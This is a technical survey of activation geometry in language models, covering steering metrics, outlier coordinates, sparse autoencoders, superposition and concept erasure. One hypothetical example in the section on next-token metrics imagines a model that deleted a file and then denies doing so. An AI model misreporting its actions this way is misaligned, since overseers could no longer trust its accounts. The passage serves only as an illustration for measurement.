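Park and colleagues compared dual and Euclidean steering at the output layer. For the language model Gemma-3-4B, they collected more than 300 word pairs for concepts such as base verb to third person and English to French. They took activations from 10,000 web texts and kept only the activations whose three most likely tokens all expressed the same value of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, they used images instead of tokens, with concepts such as carrot to broccoli and yellow to green.

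They steered until the concept's probability reached 0.9999 and tracked three quantities along the way:

- the total probability of the word pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the original and steered off-target distributions, which treat each pair as a single item
- the change in the ranking of off-target items, weighted by their probability

Dual steering did better than Euclidean steering on all three. The results are curves without summary scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. For example, on the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering toward the third person moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering put much of that probability on "to" partway through. When Euclidean steering moved "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, the top result partway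 through was a picture of a cat with a dog.

The main comparison puts Euclidean steering at a disadvantage, though. In it, both methods use the average difference in φ(h) between contexts with and without the concept. That difference is a probe, so Euclidean steering has to add a probe to an activation. Park and colleagues also tried the difference in mean activations, which one can add without an inner product. With that direction, Euclidean steering also kept the off-target divergence low for several concepts, although the rankings could still shift considerably. Some of dual steering's advantage therefore comes from avoiding the type error of adding a probe to an activation, which adding a difference in means also avoids.

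### Pulling the metric back to earlier layers

To measure a displacement δ at a middle layer, we can follow it to the output. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. A small δ moves the final activation by Jδ, so the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀGδ, with

$$G(h) = J(h)^\top F\,J(h)$$

This is called a pullback metric. It depends on the input through both J and F. It is also degenerate or nearly so, meaning that some nonzero displacements have zero or almost zero length. For example, if the last normalisation layer is RMSNorm, lengthening the activation just before it doesn't change the output, so a displacement along the activation has length exactly zero. G is then not strictly an inner product, and it has no inverse to turn probes into steering vectors.

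A small network makes both properties visible. *Concept frustration* derives the metric for a model with one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output:

$$p(1-p)\,gg^\top$$

where p is the probability of "yes" and g is the gradient of its log-odds. *Concept frustration* (2026) thus gives a metric of rank one: every displacement perpendicular to g has length zero. As the input changes, hidden units switch on and off and g changes direction.

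In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within a few hundred directions. Its median effective rank, a soft count of the directions that matter, was 2–17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where they had to approximate G, the median effective rank was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions.

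Their steering method pulls a probe back to the chosen layer, giving q = Jᵀβ, and finds the displacement δ that minimizes δᵀGδ while changing the concept by a set amount. This δ is proportional to G⁻¹q, again with a multiple of the identity added to G to make it invertible. They tested the method on three verb endings and compared off-target KL divergence between methods at equal changes in the concept. Each entry below gives the median ratio of the other method's divergence to theirs, and the share of cases in which theirs was lower.

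| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 (68.7%) | 2.22 (69.0%) | 1.77 (71.3%) |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 (93.9%) | 3.50 (84.5%) | 2.93 (85.0%) |
| Their own method with G replaced by I | 1.30 (80.1%) | 1.79 (70.3%) | 2.45 (86.7%) |

The bottom row shows the effect of the metric alone, which is real but moderate. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the difference between G and I was no longer significant, which Wang and colleagues attribute to G being more even there.

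Picozzi reports larger gains. Across 16 models, paths that followed the Fisher metric accumulated about 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than Euclidean paths with the same effect on the target. The quadratic formula also predicted the effect of small displacements well in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with a median ratio of measured to predicted divergence of 1.000. But both studies score side effects by KL divergence, which their methods are designed to reduce. Wang and colleagues prove that, within the quadratic approximation, the Euclidean metric can never do better on total divergence. The experiments show that the approximation holds at realistic step sizes, but they can't show that KL divergence is the right measure of a side effect.

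Other work uses the word "pullback" for different metrics. *Curved Inference* (2025) measures activations at every layer with UᵀU, where the rows of U are the unembedding vectors. For a vocabulary of N tokens with mean vector γ̄,

$$U^\top U = N\left(\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) + \bar\gamma\bar\gamma^\top\right)$$

So this is the Fisher metric at a uniform prediction, plus a term that measures equal shifts in all the scores, which don't affect the softmax output. It contains no Jacobian, so it treats a middle-layer activation as if it went straight to the output. A follow-up, *Curved Inference II* (2026), claims that its measurements don't depend on the coordinates. That is true for linear changes of coordinates at the last layer if U changes with them. But adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes UᵀU without changing any probabilities.

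Two other methods learn the geometry from activations instead of deriving it from outputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) pulls Euclidean distance back through a set of learned decoders. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) pulls it back through a learned encoder, which makes paths longer when they leave the region where activations normally lie. This may well be useful for steering, but both methods still assume Euclidean distance in the space that the decoders or encoder map into.

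### Choices that the probabilities leave open

Picozzi justifies the approach with Chentsov's theorem that, up to scale, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that respects statistical information. We must first choose which distribution to apply it to, and there are several candidates.

An inner product based on output probabilities depends on which outputs we count as different. The Fisher metric ignores what tokens mean, so moving 10% of the probability from "big" to "large" counts as much as moving it from "yes" to "no", given the same starting probabilities. We could group tokens by meaning before computing the metric, but then the metric would depend on the grouping we chose. Picozzi compared models by the distances between their predictions, first over tokens and then over only the first byte of the next piece of text. The average agreement between models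 hardly changed, from 0.899 to 0.910, but the two versions ranked the pairs of models differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.551.

Another is which contexts to average over. Dual steering computes a new F(h) at every step, so it has no single steering vector for a concept. Anyone who wants to state one angle between honesty and caution has to combine many contexts. Averaging F(h) over ordinary text gives something different from weighting the vocabulary by word frequency. If the model's average prediction matches the word frequencies, the frequency-weighted covariance splits into two parts:

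$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(h)\big)$$

The average Fisher metric describes uncertainty within a context but leaves out differences between contexts. Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts to build steering vectors that work on new prompts. These vectors disturbed the continuations of the reference prompts about three to six times less than Euclidean ones did. However, the metric came from those same four prompts, so the test doesn't show how much the vectors disturb other text.

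The direction of the KL divergence matters only for larger steps, because both directions have the same quadratic approximation. In the example above, "throne" stayed at 0.333 with one direction and rose to 0.377 with the other. Park and colleagues minimise KL(original ‖ steered), whereas Entesari and colleagues penalise KL(steered ‖ original), the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

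Finally, the next token may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a model has deleted a file and someone asks whether it did. It could answer honestly, "I deleted it", or dishonestly, "I never touched it". Both answers begin with "I", so a displacement that switches between them could have almost no length under a metric based on the next token alone.

Entesari and colleagues start from the divergence over whole responses, which is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts the steered model would write. Its gradient has an extra term because changing one token changes what the model writes afterwards. Estimating that term from samples is noisy, so they drop it and use Fisher matrices averaged over the unsteered model's responses. They prove that the resulting gradient is correct to first order for small steering vectors and a fixed response length. Their error bound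 sums contributions from the steering vectors at other positions, so it weakens as responses get longer.

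## Can a preferred basis or sparsity fix the directions instead?

An inner product gives the angle between any two directions, but it doesn't determine which directions are features. In the running example, u (gender) and v (language) are orthogonal and have length 1 under M. The same is true of (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which mix the two concepts, so M alone doesn't determine which pair is gender and language.

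A basis contains more information than an inner product. Declaring its vectors orthogonal and of length 1 determines M, but every M is compatible with infinitely many such bases, which differ by rotations. In 4,096 dimensions, M accounts for about half of a basis's free parameters, and the choice of rotation accounts for the rest. If we know the axes but not the lengths along them, we know M up to the diagonal matrix D that the causal inner product also leaves undetermined. A reason to prefer certain axes would therefore determine most of the geometry too. That reason could come from the network's own coordinates or from sparsity.

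### Why neurons have axes

A feed-forward block applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately. The ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, turning (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the hidden units form a privileged basis. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each unit represents one concept. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) point out in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

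No such nonlinearity acts directly on the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* explains that a block's input weights can cancel a rotation of the stream before the nonlinearity, so the stream's coordinates have no special role of this kind. In trained models, however, some coordinates look very different from the rest.

### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

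Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation would look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis of the model's activation coordinates was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

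Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were at least as large.
- They rotated a finished model. The loss hardly changed, so the model didn't depend on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates.
- They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all the blocks. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates where the blocks computed.
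- They trained another with a different rotation at every read and write. Only small outliers remained, and both rotated models performed as well as the original.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this gives every weight an update of the same size. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1), ignoring the overall sign. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

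Elhage and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination, without training a model with a different optimiser. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

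In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 for gradient descent. The gradient descent model also predicted text worst, so poor training might have explained its lack of outliers. But they then designed a version of Adam that keeps its statistics in a rotated basis. Together with a change to the attention softmax, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

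Changing the optimiser isn't always enough. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Jungwoo Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 with Muon, an optimiser that treats all rotations alike. It fell to 0.04 when they kept Muon, gave each normalisation layer a single gain and added a learned projection next to the embeddings. This is consistent with the earlier result about LayerNorm. With Adam, outliers appear whether or not each coordinate has its own gain, but even without Adam, separate gains can still favour some coordinates.

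Adam's coordinates can affect the function a model learns, as well as how its activations look. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed by a rotation of the queries and keys in each attention head, which left their initial outputs identical. Gradient descent kept the copies' outputs identical. Adam separated them at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as it separated copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56%.

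The privileged basis is therefore a real property of many trained models, but it comes from how engineers happen to store the weights. If they had stored them in rotated coordinates, Adam would have favoured other axes. A basis that arises this way gives no reason to expect the direction for honesty or gender to lie along a coordinate. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates represent nothing in the text, because the same ones are large for every input, but Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with them.

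The outliers still affect angles. Suppose two activations each have 1,280 coordinates, one of which is 20 in both, while the others are independent draws with variance 1. The cosine between the activations is about 0.24, although they have nothing else in common. Rotating the stream spreads the outlier over all the coordinates and lowers the kurtosis to about 3, but the cosine stays at 0.24. Changing the cosine would require subtracting the mean activation or using a different inner product.

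### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for axes in the activations themselves, on the assumption that each text involves only a few of the features a model can represent. It processes an activation h in three steps:

1. The encoder applies m probes to h, where m is usually much larger than d.
2. A nonlinearity removes most of the readings. The ReLU version sets negative readings to zero, and the TopK version keeps only the k largest. The resulting numbers are the codes z₁, …, z_m.
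3. The decoder multiplies each code by its own vector from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction ĥ.

For the ReLU version, training reduces

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. TopK needs no such penalty because it limits the number of active codes directly.

Without a sparsity penalty, the dictionary would be as ambiguous as the activations. If the columns of W are the dictionary vectors, replacing W with WB and z with B⁻¹z leaves the reconstruction the same for any invertible B. The penalty rules out most choices of B. Suppose two activations have codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has a penalty of 1. If B is a 45-degree rotation, both new codes have two entries of size 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. Yao and colleagues note that the only remaining changes are reordering the dictionary vectors and flipping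 their signs. ReLU codes can't be negative, which leaves only reordering.

This argument compares mixtures of a single dictionary, so it doesn't show that only one dictionary minimises the loss. Yao and colleagues say that sparsity generally reduces the ambiguity without eliminating it.

A metric also enters in two places. The more obvious one is the reconstruction error, a squared Euclidean length. After a change of coordinates A, the encoder and decoder can adjust to keep all the codes the same, but the error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ). Yao and colleagues point out that A preserves the length of every possible error only if it is a rotation. For example, suppose h = (3, 1), the dictionary contains the two coordinate axes, and only one may be active. Keeping the first axis is better because it leaves a squared error of 1, while keeping the second leaves 9. If we stretch the second coordinate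 by a factor of 5, these errors become 25 and 9, so keeping the second axis is better.

The metric also matters because it determines the lengths of the dictionary vectors. Doubling every vector and halving every code would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training with this penalty has to limit the lengths. TopK has a related problem, because rescaling one dictionary vector changes how its code ranks against the others.

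### Whitening the activations first

Whitening and sparsity can work together, since whitening chooses an inner product and sparsity can then choose the rotation. Suppose h = Az, with as many features as dimensions and uncorrelated codes of variance 1. The covariance of the activations is C = AAᵀ, and whitening turns A into C^(−1/2)A. This matrix is a rotation, because

$$C^{-1/2}A\,A^\top C^{-1/2} = I$$

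Sarawatula and Klindt simulated this in two dimensions and found that the directions that gave the sparsest codes matched the true features only after whitening. In language models, however, features are often correlated and may outnumber the dimensions. The derivation then no longer guarantees that whitening leaves only a rotation to find.

They also trained autoencoders with 16,384 or 65,536 items on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. The table gives averages over all settings. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of classifiers that use a single code. Correlation removal measures how well deleting 20 items removes an unwanted concept, such as gender in a profession classifier. Targeted perturbation measures whether deleting the items for one class affects only that class.

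| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing in both the ReLU and TopK versions but made reconstruction somewhat worse. It produced large gains on the last two measures only with ReLU, which still scored lower on them than TopK did without whitening. For TopK, the changes on those two measures were not statistically significant.

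These gains may not come from a better metric. Sarawatula and Klindt apply the sparsity penalty in whitened coordinates, but they transform the reconstruction back before measuring its error. The encoder could absorb the whitening matrix and the decoder its inverse, which would give an ordinary autoencoder with the same codes and loss. So the gains must come from how training starts and proceeds, or from any limit on the lengths of the dictionary vectors, which would apply in whitened coordinates. Sarawatula and Klindt credit easier optimisation. If they had measured the error in whitened coordinates too, low-variance, perhaps noisy directions would have counted as much as high-variance ones.

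### Do two dictionaries agree?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features when their random starting weights differ, which suggests that sparsity alone does not determine the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary items on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs. ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

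Smaller dictionaries agree more. For autoencoders trained on data from Google's Gemini, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of items in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active items, which may explain part of the drop.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. Deleting stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones.

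They conclude that the unstable features are often different bases for the same subspace, because a subspace fitted to one run's unstable features also fitted those of other runs well. But the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of that of the whole space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average vector.

We should expect some disagreement between dictionaries if a feature needs more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle looks the same after any rotation within its plane, so its shape doesn't favor any pair of axes, and two dictionaries could describe it with different items.

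The percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if their dictionary vectors have a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter rule that requires the probes to match too. Both rules use Euclidean cosines. The vectors u and v from the running example have a cosine of 0.71, so the first rule would count gender and language as the same feature, although they are orthogonal under M.

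### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If m features share d dimensions and m is larger than d, their vectors are linearly dependent, so they don't form a basis, and many different combinations of them give the same activation. As with the causal inner product, no choice of M can make more than d of them orthogonal.

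Some overlap between vectors is unavoidable, given the earlier minimum of 1/d for the typical squared cosine. For 16,384 vectors in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors is at least 0.035 under any M. This is small, but it could add up to a large error if thousands of features were active at once, so superposition depends on sparsity.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how sparse the features have to be. They write an activation as a sum of representation vectors a_j, each multiplied by the value z_j of its feature. Applying the probe b_i gives

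$$b_i^\top h = z_i\,b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,b_i^\top a_j$$

To recover z_i, the product b_iᵀa_i should be close to 1 and the products b_iᵀa_j for every other feature j should be close to 0. If at most k features are active, their values lie between −1 and 1, and each unwanted product is smaller than ε/k in absolute value, the total interference stays below ε. For a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is provably enough, and linear probes provably need nearly that many. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k). Both bounds grow with the logarithm of m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

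These conditions only involve applying probes to vectors, so they hold in any coordinates. They place no direct limit on the angle between two representation vectors, or between a feature's representation vector and its own probe. Garg and colleagues show in their Proposition 9 how odd the geometry can be. In a slightly simplified version, start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_m and add two further dimensions with unit vectors a* and b*. Then set

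$$a_i = c_i + 3a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + 3b^*$$

Because a* and b* are orthogonal to each other and to every c_i, b_iᵀa_j equals c_iᵀc_j, so the probes work exactly as well as they would without the additions. But the cosine between a feature's vector and its own probe is only 0.1, while any two features' vectors have a cosine of about 0.9.

A change of coordinates undoes this. Shrink the a* coordinate of every activation to a tenth and stretch the b* coordinate tenfold. The probes change in the opposite way, so their readings stay the same:

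| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of b_i on a_i | 1 | 1 |
| Length of a_i and of b_i | 3.16 | 1.04 |
| Cosine between a_i and b_i | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between a_i and a_j | about 0.90 | about 0.08 |

Where the architecture permits such stretches at the point where activations are read, the odd and tidy geometries describe the same function. The residual stream of an RMSNorm model permits only rotations and overall rescaling, so there the two geometries would describe different functions.

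Proposition 11 rules out the odd geometry by limiting the lengths. If no representation vector or probe is longer than γ, then the cosine between a_i and b_i is at least (1 − ε)/γ², and the cosine between two representation vectors is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{1-\varepsilon}+\sqrt{1-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}$$

The same limit applies to two probes. When γ is 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's vector coincides with its probe and different features become orthogonal. But the result is sensitive to γ. At γ = 1.1, with ε still near 0, it allows a cosine of up to 0.56 between two features.

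Limiting the lengths assumes most of what the limit is meant to establish. The product b_iᵀa_i is the length of a_i times the length of b_i times the cosine between them. If the product is 1 and neither length exceeds 1, both lengths and the cosine must be 1, so the limit amounts to requiring that the vector and the probe coincide under the Euclidean inner product. Weight decay gives some reason to expect short vectors and probes, but it also measures length with the Euclidean norm. Sparse autoencoders don't automatically meet the condition. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, normalise the dictionary vectors but not the probes.

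Garg and colleagues say that this difference between encoder and decoder weights has led to confusion about which of them is the "true" feature. This can affect which features researchers count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive only if the cosine between its probe and its dictionary vector exceeds 0.1. Replacing the 3 in the construction above with 4 lowers the cosine to 0.06, so the filter would discard every feature even though the probes read them as accurately as before. In that study's autoencoders, the cosines fell into two well-separated groups, so the exact threshold made little difference.

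## Do interventions pick out one direction?

Angles between directions depend on an inner product, but we can test what a direction does without one. For example, if adding a vector to a model's activations makes its answers more formal, the vector seems to represent formality. This test gives the same answer in any coordinates. However, many different vectors can pass it, and choosing one of them often requires an inner product.

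### Vectors with the same effect

Let J be the Jacobian of the output scores with respect to the activation at some layer. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by about Jv. If Jn = 0 for some other vector n, then

$$J(v+n) = Jv$$

so v and v + n have the same effect to first order. The vectors n with this property make up the null space of J, whose dimension is d minus the rank of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that a model's behaviour can't determine its steering vectors.

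The algebra is correct, but the Jacobian J differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose J is (1, 0) on one prompt and (1, 1) on another. Adding n = (0, 1) to a steering vector then leaves the score unchanged on the first prompt and raises it by 1 on the second. No nonzero vector lies in both null spaces, so the two prompts together determine the steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the ambiguity extends only to vectors in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. They argue that such vectors exist but don't compute any Jacobians.

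The final activation has no null space if the unembedding vectors vary in every dimension. An approximate version of the argument is plausible in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues' pullback metric for Llama-3-8B had a median effective rank of about eight, so on a given prompt most displacements hardly affect the next token. But the eight or so directions that do affect it may differ between prompts.

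### Testing the argument on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email and one for a text to a friend. The steering vector v was the difference in mean activations between the two sets of prompts at the middle layer.

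They generated text with v and with v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to it, then used classifiers to score both sets of texts for the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

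The cosine between v and the first principal component of the activations ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27 in all ten cases.

These results would support the argument if both vectors clearly changed the trait, but two vectors with no effect would also produce a Cohen's d near zero. The paper plots trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 but gives no numbers for how far v moved any trait from its unsteered level.

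The added vectors may also be too small to matter. They have length 1, and the paper doesn't state the length of v. If v has length 10, adding one of these vectors turns it by less than 6 degrees.

Even a longer random vector should hardly affect a single trait. Let g be the gradient of the trait score with respect to the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with g, a random vector of the same length changes the trait only about 5% as much as v does. This would be true even if J had no null space, so the experiment can't show that J has one.

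In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath used orthogonal vectors as long as v and measured how far they moved the next-token scores. The shift was 85–105% as large as v's in Qwen and 54–84% as large in Llama, so these vectors are far from the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the orthogonal vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v is a larger change. If v has length L, adding the orthogonal vector is a change of length L, while replacing v is a change of length about √2·L. We would therefore expect the ratio of the score changes to be about 0.71 if all directions affected the scores equally. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67–0.73. Those for Llama were lower, at 0.47–0.68, as we would expect if v affects the scores more than a random vector does.

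Their estimate that 86–94% of the activation space has no effect also doesn't measure the null space of J. They computed the covariance of activations over 200 prompts and counted the directions with little variance. Adding a direction along which activations never vary can still change the output, and they concede that they haven't shown that the low-variance directions are the ones with no effect. With one activation per prompt, the covariance has rank at most 199 anyway. The percentages are wrong even by the paper's own definition, since a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions leaves 98.6% of the space, not the reported 94.3%.

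The two sentiment vectors from Llama could have the same effect even though their cosine is −0.54. For example, if J = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 1.83) and (1, −1.83) have the same effect and a cosine of −0.54. However, the part of each vector that has no effect is then almost twice as long as the part that has one.

The results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the vectors barely changed the traits at the strength Venkatesh and Kurapath used. A principal component has no natural sign, because if p is one then so is −p, and to first order the two have opposite effects on a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't say how they chose the signs. Unless they matched them to v's effect, strong steering should have produced a large Cohen's d in some of the ten cases, but none had one. Comparing v with −v would check whether the steering had much effect.

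Some of their other results count against equivalence. When they tried 50 random directions per trait, the average Cohen's d exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model. When they tested whether the results held on other kinds of prompts, the average for random directions reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to classifier scores varying more for these traits, but for the same gap in means, more variation lowers Cohen's d because it increases the standard deviation.

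So the null-space argument stands as a piece of linear algebra, and these experiments add little support for it.

### The shortest vector depends on the inner product

Suppose the ambiguity does exist, and J is (1, 0) on every prompt. Every vector (1, t) then has the same effect. One might pick the shortest of them, on the grounds that any extra length does nothing. The squared lengths are

$$1+t^2 \quad \text{(Euclidean)}, \qquad 1-2t+2t^2 \quad \text{(under } M\text{)}$$

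where M is the earlier matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), now used on activations. The Euclidean length is smallest at t = 0, which gives (1, 0). Under M it is smallest at t = 0.5, which gives (1, 0.5).

This is the old problem of converting a probe into a steering vector. A J with a single row is a probe, because it maps an activation to one number. The shortest vector with a given effect is a multiple of M⁻¹Jᵀ. Here M⁻¹Jᵀ is (2, 1), which points the same way as (1, 0.5).

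An inner product based on the output probabilities can't single out one of the directions (1, t), because it measures a displacement by its effect on the output. Under it, (0, 1) has length zero and every (1, t) has the same length. If we add a multiple of the identity, as the pullback methods do, that Euclidean term makes (1, 0) the shortest.

A difference in means selects one vector without an inner product. If the activations for formal and informal texts differ by (1, 0.3) on average, the vector is (1, 0.3). But its second coordinate has no effect on the model's output. It only describes how these texts differ, and other texts could give a different value.

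### Removing a concept takes a probe as well as a vector

Removing u from v in the earlier example took a probe as well as a vector. For any probe w and vector s, the removal is the projection

$$P = I - \frac{s\,w^\top}{w^\top s}$$

The projection sends s to zero and leaves any activation x with wᵀx = 0 unchanged. In the Euclidean metric, it is orthogonal when w = s and oblique when w and s point in different directions.

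In the earlier example, the oblique projection with w = (1, −1) removed u and left v as it was, which the orthogonal one did not. The drawback is that it stretches other activations, sending (0, 1) to (1, 1), for example. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), any linear map that keeps one direction exactly and deletes another must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

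where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. That is 1.41 for u and v, and about 7 for directions with a cosine of 0.99. An orthogonal projection never stretches anything, but it shrinks the direction we want to keep to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. (Both figures use Euclidean lengths.)

*LEACE* gives a reason to choose a particular w. It proves that no linear classifier can recover a concept from the activations after an edit if and only if every class then has the same mean. For a concept with two values, the projection must therefore send the difference in means to zero, so s = Δμ. This condition leaves w free, and *LEACE* chooses the w that makes the average edit as small as possible.

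This choice doesn't depend on how we measure the edit. Scale w so that wᵀs = 1, and measure activations from their mean. An activation x then moves by (wᵀx)s, and under an inner product M the average squared size of this move is

$$(s^\top M s)\,(w^\top \Sigma w)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. M appears only in the first factor, which w can't change. The best w is always proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is also the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant. So LEACE combines the usual steering vector with the classical probe.

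In the example, let Δμ = u and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then w is (1, −1), and the average squared edit is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection. Using another inner product would change both numbers by the same factor.

LEACE thus removes the need to choose M, but it uses the covariance Σ, which depends on the texts. Its projection is orthogonal under the inner product Σ⁻¹. The argument also assumes that the best edit is the smallest one on average, but that edit may still remove other information that the model uses.

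The choice of projection can greatly change the estimated causal effect of a concept. The *LEACE* paper compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features, by erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) before every block of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left it at 0.69.

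Both SAL and LEACE stop linear classifiers from recovering the part of speech. The paper concludes that SAL also damages other features, and that using it alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean activation, so the projection may not explain the whole gap between their results. Whatever the cause, the measured effect of removing part of speech depends on the method used to remove it.

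### The dispute over subspace patching

Another kind of intervention copies activations from one text to another. Activation patching runs a model on a base text, replaces an activation h_b with the activation h_s from a source text, and records how the output changes. Replacing the whole activation doesn't require an inner product. Subspace patching replaces only the component along a unit vector d:

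$$h_b + d\,d^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

The patch uses the same array d to measure the difference between the activations and to set the direction in which to add it. Researchers often find d with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains d so that the patch produces a desired output.

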